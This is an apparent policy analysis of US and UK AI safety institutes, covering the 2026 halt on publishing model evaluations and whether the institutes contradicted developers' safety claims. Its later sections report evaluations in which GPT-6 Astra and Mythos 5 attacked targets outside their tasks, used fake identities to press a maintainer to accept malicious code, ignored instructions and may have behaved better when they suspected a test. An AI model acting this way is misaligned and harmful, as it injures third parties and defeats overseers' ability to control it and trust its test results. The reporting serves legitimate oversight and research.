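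CAISI's staff may also have had little choice about whose models to write about. NIST's DeepSeek announcement says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations" of leading Chinese models, but it mentions only a duty to assess American systems. Similarly, the current list of duties on NIST's website assigns the search for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors only in connection with adversaries' systems. In this respect the double standard is government policy and may have little to do with the institute's own preferences.

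This policy had support in Congress. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, which was among his main arguments, and for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

CAISI's results hold up fairly well against UK AISI's tests of two of the same models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which UK AISI published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

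CAISI plotted American models against Chinese ones, while UK AISI divided models into open and closed. UK AISI wrote that open weights bring benefits as well as lasting risks. It also noted that the Chinese models were cheaper to run, with a full attempt at "The Last Ones" costing about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Safeguards barely hindered its tests of these models, but it treated this as a general problem with open weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The same facts can therefore support a report about China or one about open models, and CAISI's mandate led it to write the first.

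The results also depend on which American models are used for comparison. In the DeepSeek evaluation, "U.S. models" meant four products from two companies. MeriTalk noted that these did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have narrowed the gap on some measures, particularly misleading political answers, though there is no way to tell by how much.

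UK AISI's record is a different test because most of the models it names are foreign. Its critical headline about GPT-6 Astra shows that it will embarrass an American partner, but not how it would treat a British one. The closest case to a British partner is Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but American-owned. No title or summary in UK AISI's list of posts names a Google model.

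## Who inside government can stop an institute from publishing?

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, even though the institute belonged to the Commerce Department. The instruction is not public, so outsiders have to infer its scope from press reports and what CAISI published afterwards.

### The order of 2 June

A week before the halt became public, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces the order's text with comments by CNAS researchers. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA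 director decides which models are above the threshold for "covered frontier models".

The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it a "mystery" that the institute was not at least a joint leader, given its experience.

The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not provide for telling the public, but it does not forbid CAISI to publish. The classified process covers only cyber abilities, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. An instruction to stop publishing all model assessments therefore went well beyond the order's text.

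### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the pause, on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

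The reported reason for the instruction was security, amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. No official appears to have given this reason publicly. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that Trump's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort".

Cairncross runs a White House office and has no formal place in the chain of command from CAISI through NIST to the Commerce Secretary. A later report may explain how he could give CAISI orders. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to manage the institute jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If so, Lutnick had given away some control over CAISI two months before the halt. The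 account is third-hand, because Reuters was relaying a story from The Information, a technology news site, which had it from a senior Commerce official.

Rivalry between officials may also have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross was also in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Rival officials can less easily bypass an institute that publishes its own findings, but there is no direct evidence that this was a motive.

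In the same week, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue only days earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the results had little influence on the decision. Because CAISI did not publish its findings, Anthropic's customers could not compare them with the government's action.

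### What the halt covered

The halt was partial. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 both came out in July, and the GLM-5.2 report included scores for named American models.

Officials may have exempted Chinese models, which would fit the administration's wish to publicise their weaknesses. Or they may have exempted open-weight models, which the testing framework completed in August reportedly leaves out. They may also have relaxed the instruction after complaints. The July reports don't show which explanation is right, because both models were Chinese and both developers had released or planned to release the weights.

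The timing is also odd for a pause tied to the order. CAISI published two assessments while officials were still working on the framework, but it appears to have published none since 23 July. Officials finished the framework around the 60-day deadline of 1 August, so if they had needed silence only while they designed it, CAISI could have resumed publishing that month.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, so a lack of leadership may be part of the explanation. But by November the reported reason for a temporary pause no longer applied, and the government had not announced that the pause was over.

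An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, was too broad in saying that the institute, by then called CAISSI, had "stopped publishing its research". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI published on 28 October through a partnership with CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces draft guidance that CAISSI itself released on 24 November on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for "superintelligence".

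By late 2026, CAISSI was publishing work on methods. This work can help other testers, but customers can't learn from it how a particular product performed. In late November, NIST still featured July's GLM-5.2 report on the institute's web page. The institute does not appear to have resumed publishing model assessments by December.

### More than 40 evaluations, but few reports

In May, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, a count of completed evaluations rather than published ones. Some critics nevertheless implied that the halt ended a large public archive. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

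The institute had made far fewer public by the time of the halt. It had published five main reports on named commercial models, two joint reports on American models in 2024 and three on Chinese models under the CAISI name. The two assessments in July brought the total to seven, not counting the joint exercise with Llama 3.1, which compared testing methods.

The share of evaluations with public reports may be even smaller than seven in 40. NIST gave the total while describing tests under agreements with developers, and no Chinese developer is known to have such an agreement. If the total covers only those tests, it would exclude the Chinese models, and the public would have seen reports on only two of the 40 or more evaluations, assuming the count goes back to 2024.

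The halt therefore ended a small flow of reports. Most of the secrecy predated the halt, and CAISI had not published a report mainly about an American model's safety since 2024. In June, officials outside the institute reportedly took over the decision whether to publish.

### The framework that only the companies have seen

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to present the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan's Fortune newsletter *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

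Nolan's sources described parts of the framework. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's employees may have limited access. It is unknown whether the framework contains any rule about publishing results.

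On 1 September, Protect Democracy, the non-profit that had asked for the text in August, filed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit against the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the government is deciding which companies can release products, and who can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Whether the government decides what companies can release is disputed, because it describes the framework as voluntary.

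The parties reached an agreement in September about producing documents, but the government then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

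| Record | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Confidentiality of internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", June to September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

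The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". For the messages to companies, it added that the trusted partners came from the companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework, its legal basis and the names of trusted partners, so even a complete victory would not make CAISI's test results public. That information could show whether the government has promised companies to keep findings secret, which would help explain the lack of reports on American models.

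### Objections from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios, with only a copy to Lutnick (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd evidently thought the White House had the power to let CAISI publish again. He supported the NSA's role in protecting critical systems and argued that open findings help researchers and companies that build models and tests. But he asked the officials to allow publication only "to the extent possible", which would leave the decision with them.

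Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. His letter focused on Chinese propaganda (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the latest evaluations no longer included such findings.

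The reports support him on that point. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that December both covered political content. Its GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on overall capabilities, cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on propaganda or censorship. CAISI may not have run those tests, so the omission does not prove that officials suppressed results. Even so, the presidential plan called for publication only "as appropriate", which left officials free not to publish.

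Khanna also asked why the Commerce Department had removed documents about CAISI's testing agreements. According to Transformer, in May the department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The June order cannot have been the reason, because it came later.

Khanna also asked about the institute's leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer partly attributed his removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall replaced him and left about three months later. Khanna's letter first describes Fall's departure as a resignation and later, citing press reports, as a removal by the White House, so the evidence of political pressure is stronger for Burns. A government that can dismiss an institute's head this quickly may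 not need to forbid particular reports, because the next head will know that publishing them could lead to dismissal.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No reply from Lutnick appears to be public.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' summary of The Information's story. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

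The Associated Press added in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

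None of these reports describes the White House changing a result. But the arrangement would make such a change harder to detect, because staff could learn what their superiors wanted before writing anything down. It would also put Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the reports in June, directly in charge of some of the people who would have to propose new ones.

Congress could give CAISSI more protection. Transformer noted in July that the institute's duties had no basis in statute, and that one bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A statutory role would make the institute harder to abolish. Whether it would keep publishing reports depends on the bill's wording, since the law could authorize it to test models without requiring it to publish what it finds.

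### The case for secrecy

If the government published its cyber benchmark, hostile states could work out which attacks it can detect and which it would miss. This is the best argument for secrecy, and Hickok (2026) acknowledges it in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the policy. Developers could also prepare for a known test, as UK AISI worries, and a high score might guide attackers to a model.

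There was also a reasonable case for a short pause in June. The NSA and other agencies were still deciding what to classify, so CAISI could have published something they were about to make secret. The government cannot withdraw a report once people have downloaded it.

James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that testers can protect a test without hiding its results. They often keep benchmark questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. The institutes' 2024 reports similarly gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rates without explaining how to reproduce the attacks.

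By staying silent, CAISI also kept little information from attackers. UK AISI had published Mythos Preview's cyber results in April, and CAISI published scores for the same model in July. The government would hardly have released those scores a month after the halt if they were too dangerous to publish. The security argument also doesn't cover findings about propaganda, because knowing that a chatbot repeats a party slogan does not help anyone break into a computer.

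Hickok's main objection was the lack of accountability. Companies in the programme will presumably learn how their models scored, while the public will not. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She contrasted this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can later examine. Nolan also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight under civilian control. Trahan argued that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

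These replies are convincing against a general ban on model assessments, but much weaker against keeping cyber test questions secret or withholding a detailed result until the developer has fixed the weakness. Sanders also saw a practical advantage in classification, because officials could adjust the threshold as models improve, but he added that this requires much more trust that they are deciding appropriately. A government that has withheld both the framework and the reasons for the halt has given outsiders little basis for that trust.

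### Ministers and UK AISI

British ministers have at least as much formal control over UK AISI, because it is part of DSIT. It is unclear who gives final approval for publication or whether a minister sees the text first. Ministers' general statements in Parliament about when the institute publishes do not answer either question.

In 2024 the institute's leaders welcomed a plan to put it on a statutory footing, but Parliament does not appear to have passed a law to do so, and the institute remains part of the department. A minister could therefore probably stop one or all of its reports without a change in the law.

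There is no known British equivalent of the June halt. UK AISI kept naming American models through October 2026, sometimes under critical headlines. Developers also publish some of its findings themselves. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. If a minister blocked a UK AISI report, a developer could still describe the result, but the developer would choose the wording.

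UK AISI is close to political power, however. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. Transformer treated these ties as a source of influence, which they probably are, but they also mean the institute can stay relatively open only as long as ministers want it to.

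An American official can also limit what UK AISI can publish. In September 2026, Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. The request was short-lived, but it could have deprived the institute of early findings on American models without any British minister blocking a report.

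## Has any institute publicly contradicted a domestic partner's safety claims?

Neither the American nor the British institute appears to have publicly contradicted a domestic partner's safety claims. UK AISI came closest in September 2026, when it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than its predecessor did. Twenty-five days earlier, OpenAI had written that the new model was better at staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI is American, so at most UK AISI contradicted a foreign partner.

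Many findings embarrass a developer without showing that it said anything false. A company can truthfully write that its new model resists jailbreaks better than the old one, while testers truthfully report that jailbreaks still usually work. A case counts here only if it meets four conditions:

- the institute published a finding that names the developer or its model
- the developer had already made a specific claim about safety
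- the claim and the finding cannot both be true
- the developer is based in the institute's own country and works with it under an agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI are domestic partners of the American institute only, although both have signed memoranda with the British government. UK AISI has one domestic partner among the leading developers if Google DeepMind is classified by its London headquarters, and none if it is classified by its American owner.

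| Finding | Institute named the developer or model? | Specific earlier claim? | Incompatible with the claim? | Domestic partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, joint report, 2024 | Yes | Yes, mostly relative to the earlier version | No | Yes, for US AISI |
| OpenAI o1, joint report, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for US AISI |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, 2025 | Yes, but OpenAI gave the details | None that the flaws disprove | No | Yes |
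| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI, 2026 | Yes | None known about this kind of behaviour | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's models, UK AISI | No such finding known | – | – | Debatable |

### The American institute and its partners

Of the publications that carry the American institute's name, the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most critical of an American model. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in its *Model Card Addendum* that the new model's overall harm rates were "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the earlier Sonnet, and that the model was "better able to recognize adversarial prompts". The institutes then found that known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases.

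These statements are compatible. Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor and did not claim that it would withstand a determined attacker. It also admitted that the model struggled with requests framed as fiction or role play. The remark about adversarial prompts comes from a passage on prompt injection, in which someone gives a model instructions that change its intended behaviour. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but the institutes measured how often the model answered harmful requests. They found mixed evidence on whether the new model was better or worse than the old one.

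Anthropic's other main claim was that the model did not need the company's stricter ASL-3 protections because its abilities were too weak to require them. Weak safeguards do not disprove this claim, and the institutes did not assess the model against Anthropic's policy.

Some of Anthropic's own figures are less consistent with its claim than the institutes' results are. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, the upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the earlier version. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, 5.3% instead of 11.0%, so it seems to have become more permissive in general. The harm rates came from a separate exercise, in which Anthropic's staff probed the model in six languages and 14 policy areas, so those rates could have improved even though the model refused fewer toxic prompts here. To challenge the claim, an institute would have had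 to repeat that exercise or look into the difference.

The o1 report gives even less reason to say that the institutes contradicted OpenAI. In its system card, OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low under its own framework. That rating is consistent with the institutes' finding that o1 was roughly as capable as other models already on sale, though better at cryptography. OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, but the institutes published no safeguard results that could confirm or refute this.

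In 2025, CAISI found a more serious problem in an American product, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July to browse the web and operate a computer on a user's behalf. Two security flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI published the details in September, in a post about its work with the American and British institutes. It said it had fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

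OpenAI does not seem to have claimed that the agent was free of such flaws, so CAISI's discovery did not show that the company had said anything false. Private disclosure and a quick repair were probably best for users. But OpenAI described the flaws after the repair and in its own words, and it could present a serious weakness as an example of successful cooperation with government. NIST published little about how serious CAISI considered the flaws and referred readers to the companies' posts.

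The export controls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 do not count either, because they were a government action rather than an institute's finding. An official may restrict a product for political or diplomatic reasons, or as a precaution, so the controls do not show that Anthropic's safety claims were wrong.

### GPT-6 Astra, the closest case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Alignment means how reliably a model acts as intended, including respecting the limits people set for it. The second claim is unusually useful to an outside tester because it predicts which of two named models will do better on a particular kind of behaviour.

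UK AISI published its results on 28 September under the title *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers gave each model difficult hacking challenges with a specified target. The model appeared to have internet access, and its starting notes usually described earlier failed attempts. Other language models simulated the network and everyone on it, so the tested model could not reach any real system.

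The testers had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. They counted how often the tested model attacked open-source software unrelated to its challenge. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5, an older model, never did so in a smaller set of scenarios.

OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last comes from UK AISI.

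| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or barrier during office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task, in very hard hacking challenges | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to outside software, in simulated hacking challenges | 6% | 29% |

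OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful hacking. Souly and colleagues wrote that the filters would probably have stopped much of the behaviour they saw, which matters a great deal to customers, who use the model with the filters on. But the missing filters do not reconcile the two sets of results, because OpenAI also ran its tests of restrictions without them, and its claim was about the model itself.

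The choice of scenarios does not explain the difference either. The testers singled out the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early trials, where it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. If the overall figure of 29% includes those runs, Astra's rate in the other 90 scenarios was still about 27%.

Three other explanations are more plausible. One is that OpenAI tested many kinds of behaviour while UK AISI tested only one, so Astra could be better behaved than Sol in general but worse in this situation. OpenAI allowed for this, writing that seeing no attacks on planted targets "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use.

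Astra may also have completed more attacks because it was more capable. Many runs ended when a model failed at an early practical step, such as opening an account. A model that is equally prone to breaking the rules but better at technical work will get further, and UK AISI's headline figure counts only runs that reached the last stage. OpenAI's statement was about the model's behavior, not its skill, which could explain some of the apparent conflict.

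The most troublesome explanation is that Astra had detected that it was in a simulation. Its reasoning often described parts of its environment as fake, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that in 89% of cases in a slightly later set of UK AISI runs, Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. A model that attacks because it treats its environment as fake might behave differently on the real internet.

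Souly and colleagues could not determine how much this awareness had raised Astra's rate. They still considered the behaviour concerning because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and because it broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as permission.

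When testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, complete attacks on those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This supports part of OpenAI's position, since Astra usually respected an explicit limit. But the original instructions had already listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not one of them.

OpenAI's broad claim that Astra is better aligned could therefore still be true. Its narrower claim about authorised scope is in serious tension with UK AISI's result unless readers add "on average" or "in our tests". But UK AISI has doubts about its own simulation, so calling the claim and the result incompatible would be too strong.

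UK AISI did not say that its findings were incompatible with OpenAI's claim about Astra. Souly and colleagues compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier models without quoting or disputing what the company had written about it, so readers have to compare the two documents to notice the conflict. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the institute had begun testing before Astra's release. Results from an early version of the test appeared in OpenAI's system card, so the company knew about some of this work when it made its claim and did not keep the testing secret.

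On 9 September, six days after the launch and 19 days before UK AISI's report, OpenAI revised the system card's alignment section and expanded its warnings about how far its tests could be trusted. OpenAI did not give a reason for the revision in its change log, so there is no evidence that UK AISI asked for it.

### Mythos 5 and the July 2026 incident

UK AISI's reports on Claude Mythos 5 describe actions the model took outside a simulation. The institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, disclosed that models had acted against real people and organisations during its own tests. Staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

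In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

This was plainly an adverse finding about a named model, but it is hard to find a claim that it contradicts. Anthropic's description of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, allowed for almost any result. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" so far and also wrote that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare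 occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic is not known to have said that Mythos 5 would not do what it did in July.

Anthropic's explanation of a similar episode is a better candidate. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests with an outside evaluation company. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. The news site Forkast reported that Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure in the test set-up than to an alignment failure.

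UK AISI reached a different conclusion about its own incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, attributes the attack partly to the model. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from, then resumed the recorded attack in a simulation from just before the model submitted its code. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When testers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

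When the testers also asked the model directly about the situation, it answered correctly more often as they added edits, saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked just as often as before. They concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue with the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated.

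These results make it hard to accept a purely operational explanation of UK AISI's incident. But they do not contradict Anthropic, whose remark concerned different incidents and allowed for some failure of alignment. Anthropic had also moved towards UK AISI's view before October. In September it published its own study of the incidents it had disclosed in July. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, that study likewise found that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated.

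By the time the British investigation came out, the institute and the company mostly agreed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day and confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. The two organisations had shared and discussed findings during their investigations, and had agreed on rules for which researchers could read the unedited records.

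UK AISI and Anthropic apparently disagreed about Anthropic's newer models. The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to those it had used for Astra. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. The rates for three later Anthropic models were 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and 0% (Opus 5.5). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and the company differed on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

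Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The newer models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. If Anthropic gave most of the credit to training, UK AISI cast doubt on a safety claim without showing that it was false. A tester may not be able to honestly claim more, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test gets the same score as one that would behave well anyway.

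Both organisations had a stake in how the July incident was explained, since UK AISI looks less careless if the main cause was the model's alignment, and Anthropic's product looks less dangerous if it was the test set-up. But UK AISI accepted some of the blame in August, acknowledging that it had deliberately left internet access open, had lacked real-time monitoring for such behaviour, and had given the model faulty instructions in some runs. It has since given METR access to the records for an independent review.

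In August, UK AISI also gave a reassurance that was kinder to Anthropic than it needed to be, writing that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to invited customers without the classifiers it built into Fable 5, the version on general sale. Those customers may have been using a configuration close to the one UK AISI tested, although they were supposed to use it for defensive security work and would not normally have asked it to break into a practice network.

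A second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models on the same day in August as UK AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). CAISI, whose domestic partners include both companies, does not appear to have published anything about the behaviour.

### Google DeepMind

UK AISI does not seem to have published a finding about a named Google model that could contradict the company's claims. The titles and summaries on UK AISI's list of posts mention DeepMind only as a research partner and as a former employer of some of the institute's senior staff. A result about Gemini, Google's main family of models, could still appear in a longer study comparing several products.

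Some of UK AISI's published work may concern Google without naming it. In July 2026 the institute described how its staff tried to get past the systems that leading AI companies use to monitor their own models, and its trends report may also include Google's results. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a Google model in a list of recent incidents in which models exceeded their instructions, but they cite someone else's report rather than their own test.

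Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google's safety claims would hold up. They also cannot tell whether UK AISI is protecting a company with strong British ties or has had less to report. Its treatment of Google contrasts noticeably with its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both faced critical headlines in autumn 2026. But as far as is known, no Google model was involved in UK AISI's July incident, which led to all three of the institute's critical posts.

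### Other countries and the EU

A contradiction could also have occurred in other countries that have both model developers and a public body that tests AI or studies its safety. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, several companies in Japan and South Korea build large models, and Singapore has a national programme to develop models for Southeast Asian languages. The EU's AI Office is a different kind of institution because it enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information from developers instead of relying on them to volunteer it.

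No institute in any of these places is widely known to have contradicted a domestic partner's safety claims. This is weak evidence that none has, because it isn't based on a review of each body's publications, and English-language reporters could easily have missed a critical finding in Japanese, Korean or French. UK AISI's list of posts includes partnerships with Canadian and French bodies, but no joint finding about a developer from either country. The international joint tests that UK AISI has taken part in were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they are unlikely to contain such a finding.

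The conclusion about the United States and the United Kingdom is firmer, but it covers only what their institutes have made public. Either institute may have privately told a domestic partner that one of its claims was wrong. Developers also publish some institute findings in their own system cards, some of which now run to hundreds of pages, so an inconvenient result could be public but little noticed.

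### Deference, accurate claims or vague ones?

Institutes have had few occasions to publicly contradict a domestic partner, which explains much of the absence of such cases. The American institute has nearly all the domestic partners, but it has published no report mainly about an American model's safety since 2024. The British institute publishes critical findings, but the developers it criticises are American.

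It is still reasonable to suspect that CAISI, the American institute, defers to American companies. It has checked two Chinese developers' published results against its own, but has not published a similar check on an American company. The Chinese comparisons were about capability rather than safety, but they show that CAISI is willing to test a developer's statements and report a discrepancy. Outsiders cannot tell from the available evidence whether its silence about American companies is due to its staff, the companies or the officials above it.

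Deference explains the British record less well. UK AISI needs access from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet it put GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour in a headline and described Mythos 5's conduct in detail. It was more tactful about the developers' own statements. It could have quoted OpenAI's claim about authorised scope next to its own figures and explained how far they conflicted. Scientists often leave such comparisons to the reader, so this may have been ordinary caution rather than a favour to OpenAI.

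Developers also word their claims in ways that are hard to contradict. They tend to compare a model with their own previous one, describe an average over many tests and add that good results may not carry over to other situations. These qualifications are often scientifically correct, but they mean that a tester who finds terrible behaviour in one situation has rarely disproved the claim. To refute a claim that a model is a company's best aligned so far, a tester would have to show that an older one behaves better overall, and nobody has agreed on which situations to include or how much each should count.

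OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model attacked none of the targets planted in a set of hacking challenges. An institute could check this claim by requesting the same challenges and targets and counting how often Astra attacks them. A rate of 40%, for example, would contradict OpenAI's claim. UK AISI instead designed a new test, prompted by that summer's incidents. A new test is more likely to reveal an unknown problem, but its results are harder to compare with a developer's claim.

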